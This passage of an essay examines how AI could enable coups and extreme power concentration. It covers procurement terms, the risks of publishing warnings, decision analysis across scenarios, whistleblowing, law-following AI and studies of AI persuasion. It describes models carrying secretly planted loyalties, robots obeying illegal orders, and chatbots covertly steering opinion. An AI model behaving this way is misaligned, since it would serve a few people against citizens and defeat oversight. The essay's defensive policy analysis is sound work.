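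These rules would prevent an executive from switching off the army's AI during a coup, and the memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance. But it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of paying only lip service to civil liberties. The memorandum could also backfire. A company that wants to be able to stop abuse of its models can no longer keep an open veto over systems that these agencies depend on, so it can either refuse to sell to them or hide the veto.

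### Terms that bind both sides

Power taken from a company does not have to go to the president. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes a system in which the people, the state, companies and advanced AI systems all check one another. The paper claims that AI already has enough influence over decisions to count as a separate centre of power, but not that it is conscious or a legal person. Hadshar compares designing checks on power to writing the American constitution, where every check needed another check until the whole seemed balanced.

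A contract with mutual vetoes could restrain both a company and a government. The company could not alter or disable a model in government use without the government's consent, and the government could not retrain it or remove its safeguards without the company's. A court would settle disputes. Longview Philanthropy proposes a related idea, "red lines" for what companies will supply to governments, triggered by publicly visible events. A cancelled election might be one trigger. Because everyone would know the terms in advance, this kind of veto could deter a coup as well as obstruct one.

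The contract would also have to specify what happens while the two sides disagree. If the model stopped working, a company could paralyse the army during a war, but if it kept working, a president could finish a coup before the court ruled. The rule could vary by use, so that the government could keep using the model for air defence until a judge ordered it to stop, but would have to stop using it for surveillance or policing of citizens unless a judge allowed it to continue. In the United States, the June memorandum makes such a contract unlikely for national-security work unless Congress requires one.

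Governments can also buy from several suppliers, so that no single executive controls all of the army's AI. The memorandum gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing processes so that they can quickly adopt advanced models from more than one company. But having several suppliers also makes it easier for the government to find one that will do what the others refuse. If each supplier independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing an illegal request, the government's chance of finding one that complies is 20 per cent with one supplier, 49 per cent with three and 67 per cent with five.

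These numbers assume that one willing supplier is enough. If the army divided its weapons among five suppliers and a coup needed the cooperation of at least three, the chance would fall to about 6 per cent. Dividing important functions among suppliers is therefore safer than making each one able to do everything. The suppliers' decisions would not be fully independent, since a government that punishes the first refusal makes the next one less likely. A common legal minimum for all suppliers would reduce that pressure.

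Buyers have considerable power to set such terms. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, what governments and businesses require and buy over the next three years will determine which AI providers operate at scale, and on whose terms. It presents purchasing as a way to avoid capture by a few firms. But a government can use the same power to reward obedient companies, so legislators should write the basic terms rather than leave them to the officials who sign the contracts.

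Legislatures and courts will also need better tools. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that governments must adopt AI or fall behind the companies, but she wants the legislature and the judiciary to have excellent systems as well as the executive. A committee can't review millions of decisions by AI agents by hand. Longview Philanthropy suggests treating chat logs and records of AI agents' actions as official documents that agencies must keep. It also wants to strengthen inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government agencies. They would need protection from dismissal by the people they investigate.

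When a decision about a dangerous model is urgent, the law could let the Commerce Department block the release on its own authority for a short period, such as 14 days, and then require a court's approval to continue. The judge would weigh the harm of releasing the model against the harm of blocking it, with help from independent experts. A president could still cause trouble for a company with repeated short delays, so the law would have to limit how often the department could use this power.

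Hadshar's worry about military procurement is a reason to settle the terms for buying AI soon. Armies usually buy new technology slowly, but she worries that after years of moving slowly on AI they will suddenly move very fast, perhaps because a rival has started to use it, and will have had no practice in vetting it carefully. Officials negotiating in a hurry would probably accept whatever terms the leading company offered, or impose whatever terms the president wanted.

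## Risks of warning the public about power seizures

Legislators would have to write most of the rules that bind both companies and governments, and they seldom act on a danger few voters have heard of. Supporters of such rules therefore have to explain how a small group could use AI to seize power, but people who want power can read the explanation too. People who worry about that risk disagree about how much to publish and how to word it.

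### How a warning can do harm

An *information hazard* is true information that could help someone cause harm. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gives the crude example of a new and detailed handbook for staging a coup with AI. Most cases are less clear, and she thinks the hazard depends on what the likely readers already know. She has no technical training, so she doubts that the head of an AI company would have missed any clever way of tampering with a model that she could find. But she might notice something that the head of a state with little AI had missed, and she is more careful about publishing ideas like that.

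By this test, a general description of secret loyalties reveals little to the people best placed to plant them, who understand training far better than the public does. A list of the neglected legal powers that a particular president could enforce with cheap AI labour is more dangerous, because that president may never have thought of using them and would need no technical skill to understand the list.

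Warnings can also start a scramble for power. 80,000 Hours fears that if everyone thinks everyone else is trying to gain control, some people will try to get there first. In a made-up example, a minister values her current share of power at 10 and sole control at 12, and gets nothing if she tries and fails or if a rival succeeds. Any attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success, and whoever moves first prevents the other from trying. Trying is then worth 7.2 to her. If *p* is the chance that the rival will try, waiting is worth 10 − 6*p*, because she keeps her share unless the rival both tries and succeeds.

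She should therefore wait as long as *p* is below about 47 per cent. A campaign that convinced her that a rival would probably try could change her mind, even though she has little wish to rule alone. If safeguards cut the chance of success to 40 per cent, trying is worth 4.8 and waiting is worth at least 6 even if the rival is certain to try, so fear no longer gives her a reason to move first. But the safeguards may take years to put in place, and a warning can raise *p* within days.

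Leaders who believe the warning might also respond by putting their own people in charge. In a discussion of Forethought's coup report, one reader described a cynical scenario, without endorsing it, in which leaders install allies to supervise or run AI developers and take action against people they dislike. Anyone who then seized power would be on the leaders' side. The leaders might even speed up the race with China.

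Another reader replied that this is a poor strategy because any given leader will probably lose. Only one person or a small, tight group can win such a struggle, and allies often fall out. The reader thought leaders would do better to join everyone else in preventing a coup. In a further reply, someone agreed but doubted that all leaders would see this, since both superpowers spent the Cold War supporting dictators of doubtful loyalty.

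The cynical response would be hard to recognise, because a president who sends a crony to inspect an AI company can give the same reasons as one who sends an independent expert. Asking who can dismiss the inspector and who else receives the findings would be more useful than examining those reasons.

Finally, a warning can rally the opponents of safeguards. Some stand to gain from concentrated power, and these are the people 80,000 Hours has in mind, but many simply dislike regulation. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightens people into supporting rules that would protect it from new competitors. He also says its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*,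 replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Keeping quiet would prevent little of this opposition. Large companies employ people to read draft laws, so they would find out about a new audit requirement even if nobody campaigned for it. Legislators might then hear only from the companies.

### The choice of words

Hadshar first wrote her overview for 80,000 Hours as an article about AI-enabled coups. She changed the subject to "extreme power concentration" partly because she had come to care more about other routes to control. She told 80,000 Hours that tone was also a significant part of the decision, because "boring is good" and an article about coups seemed more likely to start a political fight.

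She starts from the fact that almost everyone would lose if a small group took control, including most people who are powerful now, which makes a very broad coalition possible. Fiery writing can split that coalition by making a safeguard look left-wing or right-wing, so that people reject it out of loyalty to their own side. An alignment audit, for example, isn't obviously partisan, but it could come to seem so if its best-known supporters described it as a way to stop one party's donors.

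American politics already has two partisan versions of the fear that a few people will control AI that everyone else depends on. Ackerman's columns warn of oligarchs who own a weapon of mass destruction. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sacks warns of an "Orwellian" government AI that would be turned against conservatives and would "curate reality". A ban on training models to serve one person or party in secret would address part of each fear, but readers of the two warnings would blame different culprits.

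Neutral language has drawbacks too. Forethought's researchers suggested that the risk of a coup might persuade people to slow AI development even though the risk of AI takeover had not, and readers of their report thought the public and governments would find coup risk easier to understand. "Coup" describes a crime someone commits, whereas "extreme power concentration" could also describe a company lawfully becoming very rich. Hadshar's wording suits a general overview for readers of every party. Someone who has evidence that an executive planted a secret loyalty in a model should say exactly that, however much anger it causes.

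### Do companies' warnings invite nationalisation?

Senator Sanders announced his plan for public ownership of half of each large AI company on 2 June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Three days later, Sacks blamed the companies for the plan's appeal. He wrote that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had begun to retreat from their predictions of massive job losses, but had already damaged the public's trust and were now facing the consequences. He added, "I could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax." Ma notes that Sacks did not support the plan, and that he faulted the chief executives for hyping AI's risks without explaining its benefits.

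Some evidence supports this view. On the same day, Trump told reporters that he was discussing a partnership in which the public would share in the companies' success, and that people were "going to like it better" as a result. So at least one person with the power to arrange public stakes saw them as a way to make AI more popular. But Ma also relays a report that Altman had first pitched government shareholdings to Trump in early 2025. That version of the idea came from a company, more than a year before Sacks wrote.

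Sacks was also writing about lost jobs. A warning about seizures of power could have the opposite effect, because voters who fear a president with too much power have a reason not to give the president an AI company. Sacks used the fear of government control this way in his post. A warning only about company leaders makes nationalisation look like the solution, so writers who think governments are dangerous too should warn about both.

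Amodei rejects the claim that the public has been misled. *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* (Newcomer and Dotan, 2026) quotes him as writing that people worry about AI "because they correctly perceive that its risks are real". He sees the challenge as turning that concern into constructive solutions before it becomes "formless anger and violence". Anthropic proposed rules that would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

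Those thresholds would spare small developers, which weakens the charge that Anthropic wants to keep newcomers out, though a fast-growing challenger would eventually reach them. Newcomer and Dotan think Anthropic is sincere because it has worried about safety since its founding, but they recall that Facebook once asked for regulation, apparently to pass responsibility to legislators. They also point out that frightening claims about a model are good advertising for it. Readers cannot easily tell these motives apart, so a warning from an AI company will convince fewer people than the same warning from a source with no commercial interest.

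### The case for speaking openly

If researchers keep quiet about how someone could seize power, they do little to hinder the people who could do it. A company leader already knows who can change a model's training, and a president's lawyers know which emergency powers exist. The silence would instead keep legislators, judges and journalists ignorant. Withholding a plan will also achieve less as AI improves, because anyone with exclusive access to a model that excels at political strategy could ask it for a better plan.

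Resistance also depends on many people knowing what to look for. 80,000 Hours accepts that the more AI development happens in secret, the harder it is for most people to oppose steps that concentrate power. Hadshar does not expect even rich and influential people to notice in time. In her interview, she predicted that the threat of war, unemployment and arguments over the rights of AI systems would distract them. They might be unable to tell ordinary collusion between business leaders from a change that would permanently take away their own influence. Some might notice and accept money to go along with it.

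Resistance to a power seizure also depends on what people know about one another. A small force like the ten soldiers in Ghana relies on the rest of the army believing that the outcome is settled. An officer who recognises an illegal order may still obey it if she expects everyone else to. If the whole army has openly discussed what such an order would look like, and not just a few senior officials in private briefings, she knows that her colleagues would recognise it too, and plotters will find it harder to bluff the army.

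The other objection to discretion is that nobody can check a vague warning. If a researcher announces that a small group could take over a government but withholds the reasons, readers have to rely on the researcher's reputation. Critics cannot find the weak step in the argument, and engineers do not know what to fix. Vagueness also makes it easier to dismiss honest warnings as fear-mongering. nonplus's estimates are rough, but they give a figure for each route, so readers can dispute one without rejecting the rest.

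People who find flaws in software commonly tell the maintainer first and publish the details once a fix exists. This works less well for flaws in a government or an AI company, because the person responsible for the fix may be the one most tempted to exploit the flaw. A researcher who discovers that the president alone could redirect the army's AI should not tell only the president. It would be safer to tell a legislative committee, the courts' own technical staff and several competing developers. If they do nothing, the case for publishing becomes stronger.

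### Public alarm in autumn 2026

Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in autumn 2026. In September, Sacks said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." By mid-October, Sanders and Casar had presented their bill to ban superintelligence, six companies had signed the White House Accord, and Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force. At least one writer, Ackerman, used an Anthropic researcher's warning about the risk of extinction, which included an estimate of that risk, to argue for nationalisation.

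The warnings may not have caused the political response. Over the same months, AI-assisted hacking was increasing, models were improving quickly, and a congressional election was approaching. Each of these could have led to both more warnings and more political activity. Some of the proposals also came before the alarm, including Sanders's June plan. There was no similar country without the warnings to compare with the United States.

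Much of the alarm was about AI that kills people or escapes control, and that fear may affect politics differently from fear of a coup. 80,000 Hours worries, among other things, that an article could give someone the idea of seizing power, but this effect would be invisible because that person would be unlikely to announce it.

Researchers could measure part of the effect by showing randomly chosen groups of voters a neutral warning, a partisan warning or no warning, then asking whether they supported audits, nationalisation or neither. If the partisan warning lowered support for audits among the other party's voters, the result would back Hadshar's advice. But researchers could not use such a survey to study scrambles for power, because these depend on a few leaders who are unlikely to answer truthfully.

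### Rules for publishing

Researchers and funders mostly give practical advice about what to publish first and who should see it beforehand. 80,000 Hours prefers developing and implementing safeguards to describing in detail how a takeover would work, because an audit method is less useful to a power-seeker than a plan. When writers need to describe the danger, Hadshar recommends keeping the public version abstract and being wary of publishing any harmful method that seems new. Writers can still include enough detail to justify a safeguard. For example, they can explain why one official should not be able to retrain the army's models alone, without describing how to get past the current controls.

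The article and Hadshar both advise writers to get feedback. The article suggests that people who lack good judgement on these matters, and have no one to turn to for it, should work on something else. Reviewers should come from more than one party, since colleagues who share a writer's politics are the least likely to notice a partisan tone. Hadshar concedes that the work will not suit researchers who need to publish everything they think is true.

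Longview Philanthropy made some of this advice a condition of funding. Its 2026 call for proposals excluded partisan projects and any that aimed to influence elections, but offered to pay for books, podcasts and videos that would help people learn about the problem and start working on it. It also sought to fund people to track secret developments, partly because, it said, the public must be well informed to act as a check on powerful organisations. One of its criteria, "project risks", required applicants to identify the most serious ways their work could go wrong, including that others might misinterpret or politicise it. Projects could carry risks, but applicants had to show that they understood them and knew how to reduce them.

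A team might track secret agreements between officials and AI companies. Its records would help journalists and legislators, but a would-be usurper could also use them to learn which executives had given in to pressure and which had refused. The team could reduce that risk by quickly publishing the terms of the agreements but letting only a court or a legislative committee see the names of the people who had resisted.

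## How to judge measures across many scenarios

Most measures against concentrated power help under some conditions and do harm under others. A single AI project may make a country safer, but only if courts and legislatures can restrain whoever runs it. Wide access to AI looks better if progress is slow enough for defenders to keep up with attackers. Nobody knows which conditions will hold, and some measures take years to set up, so governments and funders have to choose before they find out. Decision theorists have worked out several ways to make such choices.

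### An example with four scenarios

Suppose AI progress may be fast or slow, and the checks on a country's government may be strong or weak. The table shows how much each measure would change the total risk, in percentage points, compared with taking no action. A minus sign means less risk. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Fast progress, weak checks | Fast progress, strong checks | Slow progress, weak checks | Slow progress, strong checks |
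|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | +8 | −6 | +5 | 0 |
| Wide access | +3 | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| Transparency | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are based on the assumption that a single project is very useful when progress is fast and checks are strong, because it can pause at the most dangerous moment and nobody can take control of it, whereas with weak checks someone probably will. Wide access does harm when progress is fast because attackers get new capabilities before defenders are ready. Transparency helps a little in every scenario, but information alone doesn't stop anyone from seizing power.

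A measure's *expected value* is the average of its results, weighted by how likely each scenario is. If all four scenarios are equally likely, the average change is +1.75 points for the single project, −0.25 for wide access, −1.25 for transparency and 0 for no action, which makes transparency the best choice.

This could change if one scenario were much more likely than the others. Suppose fast progress with strong checks has probability *p*, and the other three scenarios are equally likely. On average, the single project changes the risk by −6*p* + 13(1 − *p*)/3, and transparency changes it by −*p* − 4(1 − *p*)/3. The single project is therefore the better choice if *p* is above 17/32, or about 53 per cent.

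Few people have an opinion about *p* itself, but many have one about the speed of progress or the strength of their country's institutions. If fast and slow progress are equally likely regardless of how strong the checks are, the single project beats transparency only when the chance of strong checks is above 80 per cent. If strong and weak checks are equally likely regardless of the speed of progress, wide access beats transparency only when the chance of slow progress is above 70 per cent. On these figures, someone who wants a single project needs to be very confident in the courts and the legislature, and evidence about China or the cost of chips would not be enough.

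### Choosing without probabilities

People who can't agree on probabilities can use *minimax regret* instead. A measure's regret in a scenario is how far its result falls short of the best result any option would achieve there. With fast progress and strong checks, for example, transparency lowers the risk by 1 point and the single project lowers it by 6, so transparency has a regret of 5. The rule is to choose the measure whose largest regret is smallest.

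| Measure | Fast, weak | Fast, strong | Slow, weak | Slow, strong | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | 9 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Wide access | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Transparency | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| No action | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Transparency again ranks first, but doing nothing is now second, ahead of wide access. Wide access has large regret only in the scenario where a single project would have worked very well. Someone who thinks that scenario is almost impossible has good reason to ignore it, but minimax regret gives it the same weight as any other.

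*Robust decision making* is a procedure for improving the options as well as choosing between them. It is meant for use when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the scenarios are or how actions lead to results. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, describes methods by which decision-makers examine a vast range of plausible futures and design near-term strategies that hold up across them. Analysts test each strategy in many scenarios, find the conditions in which it fails, change it to cope with those conditions, and test it again.

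Transparency would fail, for instance, if companies had to send their reports only to a head of government who was already planning to seize power. Suppose that in this fifth scenario transparency raises the risk by 4 points, the single project raises it by 10, and wide access lowers it by 3. If all five scenarios are equally likely, transparency now lowers the average risk by only 0.2 points, and wide access lowers it by 0.8. Transparency's largest regret rises to 7, so taking no action, which has a largest regret of 6, becomes the best choice under minimax regret.

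The analysts would then change the measure so that companies also had to send their reports to the legislature and the courts. With that change, transparency might do no harm in the fifth scenario, in which case its average would improve to −1 and its largest regret would fall back to 5, making it the best choice by both rules. Testing the change is more useful than the original ranking because it shows which detail of the measure matters most.

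A strategy can also change as events unfold. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a safety valve, which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the cuts from becoming too expensive. A government could start with transparency and create a single project only if progress proved fast and the country's checks strong. With perfect information, this would lower the risk by 2.5 points on average in the original four scenarios, twice as much as transparency alone.

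But the government might misjudge how strong its own checks are. Creating the project gains 5 points over transparency when checks are strong and loses 9 when they are weak. If the government recognises strong checks 80 per cent of the time, the plan is worthwhile as long as it mistakes weak checks for strong ones less than about 44 per cent of the time. That seems easy to achieve, but a leader who wants to control the project has every reason to call the checks strong, so somebody else should make that judgement. The calculation assumes that a late merger works as well as an early one, which people who want to merge the companies now would dispute.

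### Transparency and whistleblowers

Forethought recommends that AI developers share information about what their models can do, the specifications that describe how the models should behave, and how they use their computing power. Information about computing power could be especially revealing. If a company moved most of its chips from serving customers to automated research, an intelligence explosion might be starting. If a few executives had sole use of a large share of the chips, their colleagues and the government would want to know why. The same information would help people who worry mainly about AI takeover, so the case for sharing it does not depend much on which danger turns out to be real.

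Quarterly reports might be enough if AI progress were slow, but they would come far too late in an intelligence explosion. Rules could instead require companies to report certain events within days, such as the first internal use of a more capable model.

But transparency can do harm in some scenarios. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, two teams take more risks when they know how capable they are. Detailed reports could also help spies. Companies can reduce the danger of spying by disclosing test results but not the methods behind them, but they can't easily hide who is ahead, because the public needs to know that too.

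Disclosure rules also depend on companies telling the truth. An employee who sees a false report, or an instruction to plant a secret loyalty, may be the only person who can expose it. Whistleblower protection usually bars employers from punishing employees who report wrongdoing, exempts such reports from confidentiality agreements, and gives employees somewhere outside the company to take them.

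California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A secret loyalty might not meet this definition until somebody used it. A law meant to prevent power grabs would have to state that employees may report secret loyalties and unauthorised changes to a model's training.

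The protection will also become less useful as AI replaces staff. Suppose 20 employees know about a plot and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 64 per cent. If legal protection doubles each person's chance to 10 per cent, the total rises to 88 per cent. If AI has taken over most of the work and only three people know, the same protection raises the total from 14 to 27 per cent.

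AI systems might do some of the reporting instead. Longview Philanthropy wants to fund ways for AI in government to blow the whistle on illegal requests. An agency's AI might handle ten million requests a day, ten of them illegal. A system that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged one lawful request in 100,000 would produce about 109 reports a day, which a small office could read. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the nine real cases would be hard to find among about 10,000 false alarms.

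A leader could also have the AI retrained to stay quiet. Inspectors would need to send it fake illegal requests from time to time and check that the reports arrived.

### AI that follows the law

Law-following AI is attractive because it doesn't require guessing who will try to seize power. A model that refuses illegal orders should refuse them whether they come from a chief executive, a general or a president. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that law-following AI seemed a good, robust policy for AI in government, and credited the proposal to O'Keefe and others at the Institute for Law & AI.

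Some steps towards a power grab may be legal. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers argue successfully that these would hurt productivity. As a result, the system will plant secret loyalties in the next generation of models if someone tells it to. Law-following AI could protect people from secret loyalties only after legislators had prohibited them.

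In another scenario, during a crisis with a rival power, the head of state insists that new military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and there is great pressure to deploy them quickly. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. The developers could easily avoid this mistake by putting the law first in the specification, but somebody would have to insist on that during the crisis.

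Unclear law is a harder problem. Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders the army's AI to detain several legislators. The order cites a real statute and has the required signatures, but the AI predicts that a court would strike it down. Longview Philanthropy lists this kind of case among the open questions. If the AI obeys until a court rules, the coup may be complete before the judges meet. If it refuses, it overrules an elected government based on its own prediction of the court's decision.

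Whether the AI should refuse an order depends on how likely the order is to be unlawful and how bad each mistake would be. Let *q* be the probability that the order is unlawful, *L* the harm from obeying an unlawful order, and *D* the harm from refusing a lawful one. Refusing is better when *qL* > (1 − *q*)*D*, or equivalently when *q* > *D*/(*L* + *D*). If wrongly detaining legislators would be nine times as bad as wrongly leaving them free, the AI should refuse when it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the order is unlawful. With an order to shoot down an incoming missile, refusing a lawful order could be nine times as bad as obeying an unlawful one, in which case the AI should refuse only when that chance is above 90 per cent.

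Whoever sets *L* and *D* has considerable power, and so does whoever decides what the law means. If the AI defers to the government's lawyers, a president who can dismiss those lawyers can get almost anything declared lawful. If it deferred completely to the highest court, the judges would command the army, and presidents would have an even stronger reason to fill the court with allies.

Letting the AI predict what courts would decide does not solve this, because the company that trains it would choose the cases it learns from and could influence its predictions. The AI might also refuse so many orders that few disputes reached a judge, which would give courts little chance to correct its reading of the law.

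Deference would be safer if the interpreter could stop actions but never order them. A court with only a veto could paralyse an army, which would be serious in a war, but it could not use the army to stage a coup. The legislature could decide in advance which kinds of order must wait for a judge, starting with any use of force against legislators, judges or election officials. For other orders, the government could consult models from several developers and refer the order to a judge if the models disagreed.

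Law-following AI would be least useful where a ruler already writes the laws. Human officials often soften a bad law by ignoring small offences or warning people before a raid, but AI trained to follow the law strictly would do neither. Longview Philanthropy also asks what a model should do with an order that is lawful in its country but would cause mass harm or concentrate power. Letting the model refuse such orders would help under a tyrant, but it would give the people who trained the model more influence over a democratic government. Law-following AI therefore depends more on strong checks than its simple description suggests, though it could still stop a company executive or a general from seizing power in a country with sound laws.

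### AI tools for public understanding

Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if she had to pick one area to work on, she would pick people's ability to understand what is happening. She said she was more confident in this aim than in any particular tool, but suggested AI for checking facts and making forecasts, and publicly available tools for courts and civil society. She would also give the best models to investigative journalists, legislators and judges.

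Her main argument is that understanding helps against many dangers at once. An alignment audit can expose a secretly loyal army, but does nothing about a government that slowly stops needing its citizens' taxes. A public that understood both dangers could resist either. Better understanding would also help with problems unrelated to concentrated power.

She also considers timing. A power grab might come at the end of a long, messy process, perhaps by some new kind of organisation made up of people and AI, and today's plans for protecting the American government from coups could be irrelevant by then. Tools for understanding events would be useful throughout that process. But she sees some reason to focus on what will happen first, since AI may be able to help with later problems.

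Longview Philanthropy thinks AI could give every journalist, judge and legislative staff member the equivalent of an expert research team, but expects the market to supply too few of these tools. It would fund tests of whether models are well calibrated (for example, right about 70 per cent of the time on answers they give with 70 per cent confidence) and whether they describe other people's positions accurately.

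Hadshar acknowledges that a tool for helping people coordinate would also help plotters, but she hopes that such tools could let the majority act together faster than ever before. Which effect is larger probably depends on the tool. A dozen plotters can already meet in a room, whereas a million citizens would find it much harder to organise a protest. A tool that works in public and at large scale should therefore help the citizens more, while one that privately predicts which officers would join a conspiracy would help the plotters more. Fact-checking is safer than either, because a plotter gains little from everyone else having accurate information.

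### What the 2026 studies add

The case for these tools is stronger if AI can mislead people on a large scale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI moved people's views on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject.

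The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message, while the AI wrote 294 and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Without these limits, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and people could barely tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones. No human fact-checker could keep up with that many claims, which is a good reason to build AI that can.

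However, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's views had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. People had also agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, which few would do for a political campaign.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

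Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. Hidden persuasion had few opportunities because 40 per cent of its targets never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with few, but were no more persuaded. Users also rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

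*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that the persuasive power AI shows in studies carries over to the real world. This is somewhat reassuring about the scenario in which dominant companies use their chatbots to win over the public. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, kept it restrained, and studied one issue. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, and even a small effect could decide a close election.

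The experiment also suggests a cheap way to detect hidden persuasion. The persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can ask it the same questions every week and look for changes, and they don't need the company's permission. This would catch a campaign aimed at everyone, but it could miss a model that steered only a few judges or legislators. To detect that, their own staff would have to compare the model's answers with those of other models.

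People seldom discuss politics with chatbots. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Public fact-checking tools would therefore also have trouble reaching people. Judges, journalists and legislative staff have to ask political and legal questions in their work, so giving them good tools may achieve more than offering the same tools to everyone.

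The tools also have to be accurate. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools before the November elections, as Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The tools refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32 per cent of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

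OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, NPR, 2026). The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web interface.

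These look like ordinary mistakes, and nothing in the results suggests a company was steering voters. But a legislature relying on one such tool would inherit its mistakes, and a court working in Spanish might get much less help. The large differences between products are encouraging because they suggest buyers can avoid the worst ones by testing several. The testers' neutrality also matters. This study included questions based on attacks on Democratic candidates, and its summary mentions no equivalent for Republicans, which could make the study less persuasive to Republicans.

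### Where the approach can fail

A measure that helps in every scenario may not help enough in any of them. The invented table shows changes in risk but not the starting level. If the risk started at 30 per cent in the scenario with fast progress and weak checks, transparency would lower it only to 29. Several modest measures together might reduce the risk more, but their effects may not add up. For example, whistleblowers and disclosure rules would often expose the same plots.

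The choice of scenarios also affects which measure looks best. In the example, adding one scenario changed the best choice under both rules. Splitting a scenario in two can do the same, because people who treat every scenario as equally likely then give that possibility twice the weight of each of the others. The scenario that happens may not be on anyone's list. Asking critics of a measure to write the scenarios in which it fails would help, since its supporters are unlikely to think of the worst ones.

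A measure can also be a good choice if it helps in only one scenario. Suppose an army divides command of its autonomous weapons so that no single person can direct enough of them to stage a coup. In this invented example, the measure has an effect of −8 points with fast progress and weak checks, and 0 in the other three scenarios. Its average is −2, better than transparency's −1.25. Its largest regret is 6, while transparency's rises from 5 to 7 because there is now a better option to compare it with. The narrow measure is therefore the better choice by both rules.

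Funders disagree with Hadshar here, at least in emphasis. Longview Philanthropy asked for proposals focused tightly on a specific way AI could concentrate power, or on a defence against it, rather than on neighbouring problems such as existing inequality, though its list still included tools for public understanding. A narrow project is easier to evaluate because its supporters have to explain exactly what it would prevent, but a broad one is more likely to be useful if they have misjudged the danger. With so few people in the field, it makes sense to fund some of each and to drop narrow measures that would do serious harm if their assumptions were wrong.

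### Questions to ask of any proposal

- Which specific event would it make less likely, and by what steps?
- Who would gain authority or information from it, and who could take these away again?
- In which plausible scenario would it do the most harm, and could a change in its design prevent that?
- Would it still work if AI progress were ten times as fast, or if AI had replaced most of the people it relies on?
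- Who would interpret its terms, and could they order actions or only stop them?
- How would someone planning to seize power use it?
- What would show that it was failing, and who could then change or end it?
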